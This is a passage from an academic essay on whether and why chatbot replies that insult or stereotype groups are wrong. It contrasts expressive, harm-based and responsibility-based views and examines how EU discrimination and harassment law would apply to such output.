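
A chatbot cannot fire or jail anyone. It can mock people, as Tencent's Yuanbao did, but nearly anybody can do that, so the power condition would exclude hardly anyone if mockery alone satisfied it. It makes more sense to apply the condition to the organisation behind the chatbot. A university has power over an applicant because it decides whether to admit her, so the remark in HIDDEN meets the condition if it appears on the university's own admissions page. If she gets the remark from a general-purpose chatbot, the company that runs it has much less power over her.

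OPEN raises a different problem, because the user may not belong to the group that the sentence insults. The relevant power is then the company's power over people who may never have used its product. Hellman says the owner of a sizeable business has power through his place in society and expresses his message "in a loud voice". Google's position in web search would surely give it this kind of power. A hobbyist who runs a small model on a laptop is more like the homeowner with a spare room. The same sentence could therefore demean a religious group when it appears above Google's search results but only insult the group when it appears on the hobbyist's screen. Hellman could accept this, since she already draws the same distinction between hotels and homeowners.

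Reinhardt rejects the power condition. She argues that it is sometimes redundant, because the history of a category such as race already includes the difference in power, and sometimes wrong, because people can demean others over whom they have no power just by failing to show them the respect they are owed. Her version is easier to apply to chatbots, because an assessor doesn't have to work out how much power a software company has over the world's Muslims. But it gives up Hellman's distinction between demeaning people and insulting them, and so loses Hellman's easy answer about the tourist.

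### Does public meaning matter in itself?

The legal scholar Matthew Adler doubted that the meaning of an official act could make it right or wrong. In *Expressive theories of law* (Adler, 2000), the article to which Anderson and Pildes were replying, he noted that a utilitarian may well tell officials to say something because saying it would have good results. This is not an expressive theory, because only the results matter morally. According to Koppelman, Adler began with the simple theory that only the satisfaction of preferences counts, then added other moral considerations one at a time, including other kinds of good consequence, duties and political principles. He never needed to add what an act expresses. If a government announces that some citizens are inferior, they may lose standing or self-respect, but that depends on whether anyone listens.

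Anderson and Pildes reply that Adler confuses expressing an attitude with communicating it in words. For example, a judge who calls a vicious crime horrific but releases the criminal without punishment hasn't really condemned the crime. They also deny that expression belongs on Adler's list of moral considerations, just as multiplication doesn't belong on a list of the kinds of number. In their view, expression governs how people take the considerations on the list into account.

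Their most ambitious argument, about relationships, is that segregation laws make black people a stigmatised caste once everyone understands that those laws express contempt. On this account, the lower status consists in the shared understanding itself, whether or not further effects follow. Adler replied that he had been attacking only theories about linguistic meaning, and he agreed that the two of them were largely defending something else.

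That agreement settles less for chatbots than it did for laws. A chatbot's reply consists of words, so linguistic meaning, Adler's original target, most needs defending. The argument about relationships does not carry over easily either. For Anderson and Pildes, speaker and audience communicate by jointly acknowledging the same message, and it is doubtful whether a model can acknowledge one. A university could, if applicants and staff both understood the chatbot to be speaking for it.

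Koppelman, who sides with the expressive theorists, thinks Anderson and Pildes never show why public meaning matters in its own right. To test whether it does, he imagines a King Rex who stamps the papers of black and Jewish subjects in red, fines them for walking in the park and proclaims their inferiority. All his subjects think he is an idiot, and a private fund repays every fine, so nobody loses money, standing or self-esteem. If Adler is right, Rex's black and Jewish subjects have no grounds for complaint. Koppelman believes they do have grounds, because people need and deserve recognition from others, an idea he traces to Rousseau and Hegel.

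Koppelman supports this with a story that Thurgood Marshall, a black justice of the US Supreme Court, liked to tell. Some tourists wandered into the justices' private lift, found Marshall there and asked him for the first floor. He played along as the operator. Koppelman thinks the tourists still insulted him, since otherwise they would have had no reason to be embarrassed.

The story resembles HIDDEN quite closely. The tourists were polite, Marshall was not hurt, and the insult was their assumption about what a black man would be doing there. But the tourists were people who could have recognised him as a judge and failed to. It is much less clear that an applicant can demand recognition from a language model, or loses anything when the model does not provide it. Koppelman's argument is therefore stronger against the university than against the model, if the reply counts as the university's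 own.

### Subordination without a message

The philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks that expressive accounts put too much weight on messages. Sangiovanni (2024) sets out her position in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* and argues that it is closer to expressive accounts than she believes. Moreau holds that a group is unjustly subordinate when four things are true. Its members have less power and authority than another group across many settings. Their traits attract less consideration or more censure. Stereotypes about those traits help people rationalise the difference. Society's arrangements quietly suit the other group's needs but leave out those of at least some of the subordinate group.

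Moreau's example is a restaurant that makes waitresses, but not waiters, wear tight clothes. The rule sends a message about women, but it also makes it harder for them to move and gives them less say than men over how they look. Moreau thinks these differences in power and authority can subordinate women whatever message goes with them. Sangiovanni replies that waiters, too, have less power than their employer, and nobody calls that sex discrimination. In his view, treating waitresses differently from waiters matters because of what it means in a society that already treats women as objects to look at. He also thinks Moreau's four conditions are too broad, since gamblers and drug addicts seem to meet them all, and that she does not explain why subordination is wrong.

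Sangiovanni's reply is persuasive about the dress code, where the meaning is easy to see, but less so about unequal practices that carry no obvious message. If a chatbot gave women slightly shorter answers to technical questions, all of them polite and correct, Moreau could object directly that women were getting less help. Sangiovanni would have to find a social meaning in the shorter answers, perhaps indifference to women's needs, before he could call them wrongful discrimination. He might find one, since he sees such a message in cuts to British rural bus services that leave elderly and disabled people stranded.

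Moreau's conditions concern the position of whole groups, so they also avoid the puzzle about a chatbot's power over its users. In HIDDEN, the relevant fact would be that the remark repeats a stereotype people already use to explain why women have less authority in engineering.

### OPEN and HIDDEN

OPEN is the easier case. The sentence insults a religious group in terms any competent reader understands, and good intentions don't change what it expresses. On Reinhardt's version of the view, that is enough for it to demean the group. Hellman would also ask who presented it to the public, and would probably say that it demeans if a powerful company did. The setting could still matter, as it does for seats on a bus. The words express something different when a model completes the sentence for researchers studying prejudice in its training data than when they appear in an ordinary answer to a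 member of the public.

HIDDEN is harder because of what the reply says. Whether the applicant likes it or ever learns about the other reply doesn't matter, since Parks did not have to feel demeaned either. Suggesting that a woman may find mathematics intimidating expresses a low expectation of her confidence, and perhaps of her ability. By Hellman's stricter standard, this is like telling the child not to sing and does not demean the applicant. The office compliments that Anderson and Pildes describe support the opposite answer. They were also friendly, but they were insulting because only women received them and they fitted an old pattern of exclusion. The same is true of the remark about mathematics, and this seems the better comparison, though one mild sentence in a helpful reply is still much less serious than Mandela's shorts.

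Reinhardt holds that comparisons only help people notice that something is demeaning. He also holds that the shorts would have demeaned black prisoners even if white prisoners had worn them too. That may be true of the shorts, but it fits HIDDEN badly, because the same reassurance would seem harmless if every applicant got it.

Another objection relies on Hellman's second test, the failure to consider someone's interests. Entry to a profession is a serious interest, and a university that sent the remark to every woman and no man for a whole admissions season, without checking, would be guilty of more than a trivial failure. But this test no longer treats the two universities alike, because the team that spent months comparing replies did consider the applicant's interests, even though she received the same sentence.

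## The view that the wrong lies in the effects on people

On this view, the two universities look alike again, because the wrong depends only on how their chatbots' remark affects the women who read it. If the remark puts an applicant off engineering, it does so however carefully the team worked, and nobody has to settle what the developers thought or what the sentence expresses. Intentions and meanings matter only as evidence of a text's likely effects.

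### Thomsen's harm-based account

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, defends this approach for software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets parole or a university place. Such software often disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. He argues that this is morally bad when, and because, it causes harm, though he doesn't claim that harm is the only thing that could make it bad. He notes that accounts based on a discriminator's state of mind are likely to fit software poorly, since it doesn't have one.

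Thomsen argues that unequal treatment is not bad in itself. Suppose a hospital's program classifies tumours correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can raise the lower figure. The hospital could equalise the two by making the program worse for the majority. More patients would get a wrong diagnosis and nobody would benefit, so he sees no reason at all to do it.

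The same reasoning applies to HIDDEN. A developer could make the two replies match by also telling the man that the mathematics can feel intimidating. If the remark discourages people, this would discourage some men and do nothing for the woman. Deleting the remark from her reply would also make the replies match, and it would help her. A requirement that the replies be equal cannot, by itself, explain why deletion is better.

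A harder problem for the account is that some harms only shift from one person to another. If a university has 100 places, changing how its software ranks applicants changes who misses out but not how many. If the remark in HIDDEN stops a woman from applying, somebody else gets her place. Thomsen answers that the same bad result harms some people more than others, and that members of marginalised groups often lose more.

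He adds that unequal treatment can harm a whole group once people find out about it. In his example, a hospital diagnoses majority patients with software and minority patients by tossing a coin. Minority patients would get more wrong diagnoses, members of the minority would reasonably feel neglected and humiliated, and other people might take the practice as support for their prejudices. The last two harms also affect people who were never patients. They are the harms in his account most like those of demeaning text, but they occur only if people know about the unequal treatment, and nobody in HIDDEN has seen both replies.

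### Effects on thoughts and feelings

An insult rarely makes anyone lose a job or miss a diagnosis, so an account of demeaning text needs a broader idea of harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, surveyed existing definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all of them referred to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language. Chien and Danks treat this behaviour as evidence of the harm, which they define as a change in how people think or feel that may leave somebody worse off. For example, a lender's program might rate a woman as a credit risk but still approve her loan, and the rating may lead her to think less of herself.

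The paper lists six kinds of effect and suggests ways to measure each. Most of its examples come from psychological research on people rather than from studies of AI.

| Effect | Example | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| People consider fewer options | Men avoid nursing because others question their competence and masculinity | A questionnaire on regret about decisions |
| More stress | Black students exhaust themselves trying to disprove a stereotype and neglect their own needs | An inventory of distress |
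| More social anxiety | Someone avoids a situation for fear of confirming a stereotype | A questionnaire on social phobia |
| Conflict within a group | Members react angrily to someone who departs from the group's norms, and that person feels rejected | A scale of how strongly members feel they belong |
| Conflict between groups | Contempt leads one group to avoid or disregard another | How abstractly people describe the other group's bad behaviour |
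| Less healthy or supportive behaviour | Refugees become less likely to seek psychological help | A scale of whether people see themselves as having a mental illness |

Flattering stereotypes can have such effects too. Chien and Danks mention the stress and low self-esteem of people whom others see as a "model minority". *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* also classes these harms as effects. But it counts strengthening a social hierarchy as an effect that occurs as soon as the text appears, whereas Chien and Danks's definition requires a change in somebody's mind.

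On this view, not every harmful change is objectionable. Suppose an AI system that used to describe computer scientists only as white or Asian men starts to include women. Some men may then find it slightly harder to imagine themselves in the job. That is a harm by this definition, but those men had no right to the advantage they lost, so the change may be permissible.

### Harming and wronging

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, think that research on AI too often treats harming people and wronging them as the same thing. They follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines harm as a setback to an interest, which is something a person has a stake in. To wrong people is to treat them unjustly. An earthquake can only harm people, while a builder who puts up shoddy houses can also wrong them.

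Harm and wrong can each occur without the other. A company that justifiably lays off an employee harms him without wronging him. Conversely, an employer who fires a woman out of dislike but leaves her better off may wrong her without harming her. Similarly, if a company's software rejects a woman because of her group, but she would have refused the job anyway, the company wrongs her, arguably without harming her. Feinberg thought that such harmless wrongs were rare.

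Whether a harm is also a wrong often depends on how it came about. A cook who cuts her finger has usually just had an accident, but if her employer runs a dangerous kitchen, the same cut may be a wrong. Likewise, the remark might harm applicants to both universities equally but be a wrong only at the university where nobody checked the chatbot. This explains why the applicant seems to be complaining about the remark, yet the university's carelessness still seems to matter.

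The distinction is especially useful when an effect is tiny but widespread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remark lowers a woman's chance of applying from 50% to 49.5%. Most women who read it will do what they would have done anyway, and nobody could show that it changed any particular woman's decision. But if 100,000 women receive it, about 500 fewer will apply. Chien and Danks make the same point about job applications, where the combined effect may justify intervening even if the effect on each person is too small to do so.

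Perhaps none of those women could claim that a single reply had wronged her. The university would still have a strong reason to remove the remark, and if it learned of the effect and did nothing, the lost applications would start to look like a wrong as well as a harm. Diberardino and colleagues advise designers to avoid wrongful harms first, and then foreseeable systematic harms. HIDDEN seems to fit the second category, provided that somebody compares the replies and notices the pattern.

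### Do people mind less when a machine does it?

People react to an insult partly according to the motive they see behind it, so the same treatment might affect them differently when it comes from a machine. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested this with stories about hiring. In one experiment, 770 Americans read that either an algorithm or a human personnel specialist had systematically rated women lower than men in the first stage of a firm's hiring process. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. Participants also saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice (59, compared with 75 for the human), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

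The first 240 participants had shown no clear difference in outrage, so the researchers enlarged the sample. Five further experiments on race, age or sex discrimination, one of them with 1,503 people in the UK, found a difference in the same direction, as did a study of 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms. In the Norwegian study, the difference was largest among people who said they knew a lot about AI, which suggests that ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the difference.

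Participants' outrage also depended on who had programmed the algorithm, even though the discrimination was the same in each story. When Bigman and colleagues said that the programmers came from a firm known for treating women badly, average outrage was 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as when a human discriminated (5.85). When the programmers came from a firm run by women that paid everyone equally, it fell to 4.96. Describing an algorithm as humanlike made people see more prejudice in it but left their total outrage unchanged. That may be relevant to chatbots, which seem far more human than a program that assigns star ratings.

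The researchers found no significant gap in outrage at the company, as opposed to outrage at the discriminatory decisions, once participants knew about the discrimination. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 participants saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. The two teams shared a researcher but reported opposite results, so it would be rash to assume that people always judge machines less harshly.

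All of these experiments measured how onlookers felt about hiring decisions, not what happened to the women who got lower ratings. Those women would have lost the same chances whether a person or a machine rated them. If people are less outraged when a machine is responsible, outrage is a poor measure of the harm machines do, and companies may also face less pressure to stop that harm.

### Effects on targets and readers

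For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are widely stereotyped as inferior. Participants drew out and read a language model's stereotypes about people like them, and completed questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and feelings about their group before and after the session. They experienced stress and negative thoughts about their group, but they also gained a sense of agency because they saw themselves as protecting others from harmful AI.

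This is evidence that machine-written stereotypes can hurt, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. The sessions lasted at least two hours, far longer than people spend on one reply, and searching for insults may be stressful in itself. The selection of participants could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers asked applicants about earlier distress over the stereotype, which favoured people it had already hurt, but they also excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma.

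A machine can upset people without producing any text about their group. Voice assistants misunderstand Black speakers and people with non-standard accents far more often than other speakers. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, the researcher Kaufman explains that users can experience these errors as microaggressions, or small everyday slights, and that they can affect users' self-esteem.

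A closer parallel to HIDDEN is stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group makes them perform worse. Kim and colleagues cite women who did worse on a mathematics test after being reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics. Attempts to reproduce that result have had mixed success, so it is a reason to suspect that the remark in HIDDEN does damage but doesn't prove it.

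Demeaning text may also change what other readers believe. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people made more stereotyped judgements after using a biased AI system than they had before. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* that searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened people's gender biases and affected whom they preferred to hire. But a page of pictures exposes people to more biased content than one sentence does.

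Serrano and colleagues tested whether readers discount such material when they know that a machine produced it. In the study, 122 Spanish speakers rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Half of the statements in the main questionnaires were stereotypes from Google's autocomplete function, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The other half were accurate statements by human authors, for example that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. The researchers told some participants that AI had generated part of the list, but not which part.

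The warning did not significantly change how much participants agreed with the stereotypes. The median rating was 3, the neutral point, with or without it. Participants agreed more with the accurate statements, so they weren't just accepting everything. The study did not test whether reading the stereotypes changed anyone's beliefs, and a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a general "AI-generated" notice will protect readers.

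### Thick skins, thin skins and slow effects

If the wrong lies in the effects, it seems that nobody can wrong a person who shrugs off every insult. Thurgood Marshall was not hurt when tourists took him for a lift operator, but many people would say that they insulted him. A defender can reply that a person can suffer a setback without feeling bad. Diberardino and colleagues note that people who have adapted to poor treatment may not notice a setback that any reasonable observer would see. Even if the target is unmoved, other readers may come to think worse of her group.

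This reply covers many cases, but not all. If a text changes nobody's beliefs, feelings or prospects, a strict defender of the view has to say that it did nothing bad. Someone who accepts that an act can be wrong without harming anyone can still call the text wrong, but must then appeal to something other than harm, such as disrespect or public meaning, to explain why.

The opposite worry is that any sentence could count as a wrong if its reader is easily hurt. An applicant might take the neutral advice "check the entry requirements" as a slur on her intelligence and lie awake over it. Feinberg classed many such experiences as offences, which are unpleasant but need not set back an interest. Diberardino and colleagues count an offence as harmful only if it was reasonable to take offence, which depends partly on how lasting the cause is, whether the person sought it out and whether the reaction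 is visceral or considered. Harassment law, which can also consider the effect of conduct, needs a similar limit.

A test of reasonableness can go wrong by excluding people whose sensitivity has good causes. Diberardino and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives patients no explanation. Most patients may not mind, but one who has faced discrimination from doctors may feel so marginalised that she stops treatment. Thomsen holds that such vulnerability makes the harm greater and is no reason to discount it. It seems best to count her distress and its consequences as real harms whatever caused them, and to judge separately whether somebody wronged her, which depends on what the hospital could have foreseen and prevented.

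Chien and Danks admit that tying a psychological harm to a particular conversation might take years or decades of follow-up. Questionnaires after every chat would annoy users and skew their answers, and a chatbot often has no information about which groups its users belong to. The effect also has to be measured against a baseline. Thomsen holds that software causes harm if people could do better without it, so if a chatbot replaced a careers adviser who discouraged women far more, its milder remark might count as an improvement.

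A company can detect the effect without tracing it to any one conversation. It could remove the remark for a random half of its users and compare how many in each half go on to apply. Detecting the invented fall from 50% to 49.5% would take about 157,000 people in each half, by the usual statistical standards. A company with millions of users could do this, but an outside researcher almost certainly could not. The difficulty of detecting slow effects therefore depends partly on who controls the system, and a company that never looks for them cannot fairly cite the lack of evidence in its defence.

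A further objection is that harm does not distinguish demeaning text from other bad text. If a chatbot gave an applicant the wrong deadline, it could harm her more than an insult would, but it would not demean her. Defenders can narrow the relevant effects to those that lower people's standing in their own eyes or in other people's. Even then, a newspaper's accurate report of high crime in a district might lower its residents' standing without demeaning them. Effects are therefore more useful for judging how much a demeaning text matters than for identifying which texts are demeaning.

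### Judging OPEN and HIDDEN by their effects

The insult in OPEN could have serious effects or none, depending on who reads it. A researcher who collects examples of bias may read it without being upset, a member of the religion who was starting a homework essay may feel sick, and a reader who knows little about the religion may think slightly worse of its followers. It therefore makes more sense to judge the decision to offer a particular public a system that generates such insults at a certain rate than to judge the single insult. If the insult is rare, few users will see it, although a widely shared screenshot can reach many more people than the system did.

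HIDDEN could be worse. The remark might reach nearly every applicant with a woman's name, and since nobody finds it outrageous, nobody demands that the university remove it. But this depends on whether the remark discourages women. Some applicants may find it reassuring and apply because of it. If it encouraged as many as it put off and left everyone's beliefs about women unchanged, a strict defender of this view would not object to a chatbot that made the remark only to women.

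## The view that companies answer for what their systems say, and the law on it

Even if the remark in HIDDEN changes no applicant's plans, a company built the system that makes it only to women. A fourth view holds that judgement should start from that fact, because a chatbot's replies are part of the surroundings in which people study, shop and look for work, and whoever builds those surroundings is responsible for them. *Algorithmic Microaggressions* (McClure and Wald, 2022) defends a view of this kind.

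### Replies as part of an environment

A microaggression is a small slight that conveys a demeaning or excluding message about a marginalised group. Some theorists define it by the state of mind of the person who commits it, and others by whether a member of the group was present and felt targeted. McClure and Wald define it by its role in keeping a group oppressed, which they call a structural account. They do so because software may have no state of mind, and the person who sees an insulting suggestion in a search box may not belong to the group it insults.

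Most research on microaggressions concerns remarks between people, but the psychologist Derald Wing Sue also described environmental ones. Suppose a company lines a corridor with portraits of its past leaders, all of them white. The company may not have meant to exclude anyone, and no single portrait is objectionable. McClure and Wald argue that the company could not defend the corridor by saying it has no black employees to offend, because their absence is part of the problem.

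They extend the idea to software and distinguish stereotyping from erasure. Stereotyping comes from associations in the training data, as in OPEN and HIDDEN, while erasure comes from gaps in the data that make a system work badly for some people. In one study, commercial programs that guess gender from photographs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

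The account fits HIDDEN better than OPEN, which is too crude to be a small slight. One remark about intimidating mathematics is trivial, but the applicant may also have seen adverts that steer women towards secretarial work and films in which the engineers are men. The psychiatrist Chester Pierce, who pioneered research on microaggressions, made a similar point about American television in 1974. In one commercial, a black man pumps petrol while a white man drives. Enough commercials like this teach viewers that black people are supposed to serve white people.

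This makes it hard to say how much any one reply contributes. It also brings the account close to the view that effects are what matter, since a reply's part in keeping a group down presumably depends on how such replies affect people over time. The main difference is that McClure and Wald hold someone responsible for the pattern without first tracing an effect to a particular reply.

### Google's autocomplete

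Their main case is autocomplete, which suggests endings for a search as the user types. In 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr typed "are Jews" into Google and got the suggestion "are Jews evil?". When she selected it, nine of the top ten results claimed that they were. Google removed the suggestion, but a magazine found others in 2018, including "Hitler is my hero".

Google later adopted a policy against hateful suggestions and let users report them. McClure and Wald tested the suggestions in July 2021. "Why are Jews" brought up three harmless suggestions instead of the usual ten, while "Why are Black women" and "Why are lesbians" brought up none.

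They think this was a poor solution. Google was reacting to complaints, so it missed insults that attracted less publicity. A 2020 study found many more disparaging suggestions about older women than about older men. Removing suggestions also takes away a useful tool. Google claims that autocomplete saves its users more than 200 years of typing a day, and it could help a woman find the name for a kind of mistreatment she has experienced. Finally, they argue that Google has replaced stereotyping with erasure, because a box that goes blank for black women shows them that nobody built it with them in mind.

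The last of these objections is the least convincing, because "Why are white men" also brought up nothing. McClure and Wald reply that white men are not marginalised, so the same lack of results does not erase them. That follows from their definition, but a user who tried several groups would probably conclude that Google was nervous about the whole subject, which is not the message they describe.

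They propose that Google pay people with relevant expertise to write the suggestions. "Why are Black women" might then continue with "dying in childbirth" or "at the forefront of vaccine research". This is feasible for a search box that shows ten suggestions, but nobody can write a chatbot's replies in advance, so a developer has to rely on post-training instead. *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI* (Xiang, 2024) observes that training on people's judgements of acceptable content inevitably builds in particular views of the world. It is unclear whose views those should be.

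### The defence that the system only mirrors society

McClure and Wald deny that anyone can organise information neutrally, although companies often reply that their systems merely reflect what people write and search for, so any prejudice belongs to the public. A search engine ranks pages by relevance, but somebody has to decide how to measure relevance, and an industry makes money by working out how Google does it. Whoever designs a spelling corrector has to balance catching mistakes against altering unusual words that were right. Favouring convenience helps people with common names at the expense of everyone else. If every design involves such judgements, a company also makes one when it leaves the public's prejudices in place.

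This shows that companies make choices, but not that they are responsible for everything their systems pick up, just as a mapmaker who chooses how to flatten the globe is not responsible for the coastline. Two other replies to the defence are better. First, the systems sometimes distort what they supposedly reflect. Xiang cites an analysis in which women made up 3% of the judges in AI-generated pictures, although 34% of American judges are women. Second, accuracy is not always an excuse. The company chose to hang the portraits in the corridor, even though they may accurately record who ran it.

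McClure and Wald also consider whether users are to blame. An owner who could set a self-driving car to protect either passengers or pedestrians might share responsibility for a crash, but autocomplete offers no such setting. Users could stop using it, but McClure and Wald think it unjust to make marginalised people choose between putting up with insults and giving up valuable tools.

### Can a company answer for what it did not foresee?

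No developer can read everything a language model might generate, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for sentences they could not predict or fully control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines therefore create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for the harm that occurs.

McClure and Wald answer with a comparison from the philosopher Sebastian Köhler. People who train an animal and put it to work cannot fully control it, but they are often responsible for what it does. Companies similarly control how they train their systems and choose to release them. The comparison makes a responsibility gap less plausible, but it leaves open what kind of responsibility the companies have, since a dog's owner may be liable for a bite because she was careless or simply because the dog is hers.

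The argument from negligence requires less. People are negligent when they fail to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm, even if they could not foresee the particular event. A shopkeeper who leaves a floor wet can foresee that a customer might slip without knowing which one. Likewise, a developer can predict that some users will be insulted, though not which users or how, because chatbots are now known to insult groups of people sometimes. Tay was an early warning. Hacker and colleagues report that in 2021 a South Korean company withdrew a chatbot from Facebook after it called lesbians "creepy".

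How much care is reasonable depends on how burdensome it is and how much harm it prevents. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. When a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side is the expected harm it would prevent.

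Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company answers 50 million questions about religion a year and one answer in 10,000 is an insult. Further testing and training would cost €200,000 a year and reduce the rate to one in 100,000. Insults would fall from 5,000 a year to 500, at a cost of about €44 for each one prevented. By Hand's formula, the company is negligent if the average insult does more than €44 worth of harm. Nobody knows how to price an insult, and someone who thinks insults are wrong because of what they express would object to pricing them by their effects. But the calculation shows that a precaution can be worthwhile even when only a small share of answers are insults.

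There is also some evidence that precautions work. Hacker and colleagues cite a UNESCO study in which Meta's Llama 2 completed the phrase "a gay person is…" negatively 70% of the time. A version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained extensively on human feedback, gave positive or neutral completions 80% of the time. The two models differed in other ways, so the study does not isolate the effect of that training, but the results make it hard to claim that nothing can be done.

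Negligence can also cover HIDDEN. A developer could find the pattern with paired prompts, which are identical except for a sign of the user's group, such as a name. Researchers have publicised this kind of difference, so a company that never looks for it is probably careless. But if a company looked properly and missed the pattern, it was not negligent, and on this argument nobody is answerable for the remark.

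McClure and Wald want companies to answer for such cases too. Hacker and colleagues give the best reason, which is that whoever benefits from a tool should also bear its costs. This is a good reason to make a company correct its system and compensate people, but it gives little reason to think badly of the company's staff.

A 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice offers a possible compromise. The court held that a search company could be liable for autocomplete suggestions that violate someone's rights if it fails to take reasonable measures, especially if it does nothing after learning of the violation. Hacker and colleagues expect courts to treat language models similarly. However, the ruling concerned rights that protect individuals, so it does little to help a whole religious group.

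### Unintended harassment in EU law

European discrimination law goes further than negligence law, because an organisation can be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate or realise it was doing so. The law prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating people less favourably because of a protected trait, and indirect discrimination, which is using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without good justification.

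It also prohibits harassment, the legal category closest to demeaning text. Unwanted conduct related to a protected trait counts as harassment if it has the "purpose or effect" of both violating someone's dignity and creating a hostile environment, for example by intimidating, humiliating or offending people. Because of the words "or effect", conduct can count as harassment even if nobody meant any disrespect.

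In June 2024, Hacker and colleagues examined how these rules apply to AI in an analysis written for what became *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (Hacker, Engel and colleagues, 2026). One of their examples is a shopping website's chatbot that generates the statement that gay people should not be hired.

### Why the remark is rarely direct discrimination

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice seem to fit this example. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director said publicly that his firm was recruiting but would not take "immigrants". In the *LGBTI* case (2020), a lawyer said on the radio that he would not employ gay people, although his firm was not recruiting at the time. The court treated both statements as direct discrimination, largely because they could deter people from applying.

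Hacker and colleagues draw three conditions from these rulings:

1. The statement must have a real connection to an employer's recruitment policy.
2. It must have a decisive influence on hiring, at least in the eyes of the group concerned.
3. It must be public.

A private chat seems to fail the last condition, but they think this problem is manageable because someone who reads the remark can infer that other users are getting it too. They call this "technology-mediated publicity by iteration".

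The other two conditions are harder to meet. The director and the lawyer could influence whom their firms hired, so people had reason to take their words as policy. A shop's chatbot has no such influence, and few people would take its remark as the shop's hiring policy. The answer might differ for a chatbot that a company built for recruitment or trained on its own hiring records. Hacker and colleagues conclude that in most other cases the remark is not direct discrimination.

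The remark is not indirect discrimination either, because that requires a neutral practice and the remark is openly hostile. They consider treating the whole chatbot as the neutral practice, much as a nightclub's policy of employing bouncers is neutral even if some bouncers turn people away because of their race. This would let a court examine the chatbot's overall effect on a group, but someone would still have to show a disadvantage the law recognises, such as a lost job.

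### The four elements of harassment

A harassment claim is more promising because the claimant does not have to connect the remark to a decision. Hacker and colleagues divide the definition of harassment into four elements, which the insult in OPEN can illustrate.

The conduct must be unwanted, which is easy to show if the user was starting a homework essay. It must relate to a protected trait, such as religion. It must also violate a person's dignity, and a sentence calling a religion's followers enemies of humanity surely does. The claimant does not have to be the target of the conduct. In *Coleman v Attridge Law*, the Court of Justice let a mother claim harassment because of her child's disability. Hacker and colleagues infer that other members of an insulted group could also claim if the insult affects them seriously enough.

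The last element is a hostile environment, which usually takes more than one incident to create. In a controversial 2009 ruling, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet had not created a hostile environment, although the employer had not removed it. The court reasoned that the graffiti covered only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues think a chatbot is different because conversation is the service itself.

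Hacker and colleagues base this argument on the fact that non-discrimination law covers services offered to the public as well as employment. But as they note elsewhere, EU law on goods and services covers only discrimination based on sex and racial or ethnic origin. Protection against religious harassment by a public chatbot therefore depends on national law, such as Germany's, which covers religion. The same religious insult could be unlawful in one member state and lawful in another, unless a court treated it as an insult to an ethnic group.

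### A private chat and a presumption of repetition

Hacker and colleagues consider it a borderline case when a user sees a single insult in one conversation, because one remark seldom makes an environment hostile and the user cannot see anyone else's chats. To win a legal claim, she would have to gather evidence of how the system answers similar questions from other people.

They propose to reverse this burden. Courts and regulators would presume that the chatbot makes the same or similar remarks to others, unless the developer and the deployer prove that the sentence was "an absolute outlier" that could not have appeared in any similar conversation.

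The proposal sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, which can search its logs or run the same request 100,000 times, while the user cannot. But the standard of proof seems too strict. A language model draws its words at random, so almost any sentence it has generated could appear again, and hardly any company could show that repetition was impossible. It would be fairer to let companies rebut the presumption by showing that such insults appear below some very low rate, though a court would have to choose the rate.

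A harder question is whether insults to other people make *this* user's environment hostile. Everybody who used the toilet saw the same wall, but each chatbot user sees only their own conversation. Hacker and colleagues could reply that a Muslim user who has seen the insult once must expect it again and assume that the service treats other Muslims the same way. That seems right for someone who depends on the chatbot at work or university, but less persuasive for someone who tried it once and could easily use another.

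### Where HIDDEN falls

Hacker and colleagues reach different conclusions for different kinds of output.

| Output | Direct discrimination? | Harassment? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that members of a group should not be hired | Generally no | Possible |
| Hate speech | Yes, if it relates to a decision such as hiring | Yes |
| A stereotype, such as "men are more boring than women" | Generally no | Generally no |
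| Pictures of chief executives that show mostly white men | Generally no | Generally no |
| A label that puts someone in a wrong or insulting category | Disputed | Possible |

The remark in HIDDEN is a mild stereotype, so it probably isn't harassment. It doesn't obviously violate anyone's dignity, and a friendly sentence does not create a hostile environment. The applicant might do better with a claim of direct discrimination, since the chatbot treated her differently because of her sex, but she would have to show that this put her at a disadvantage.

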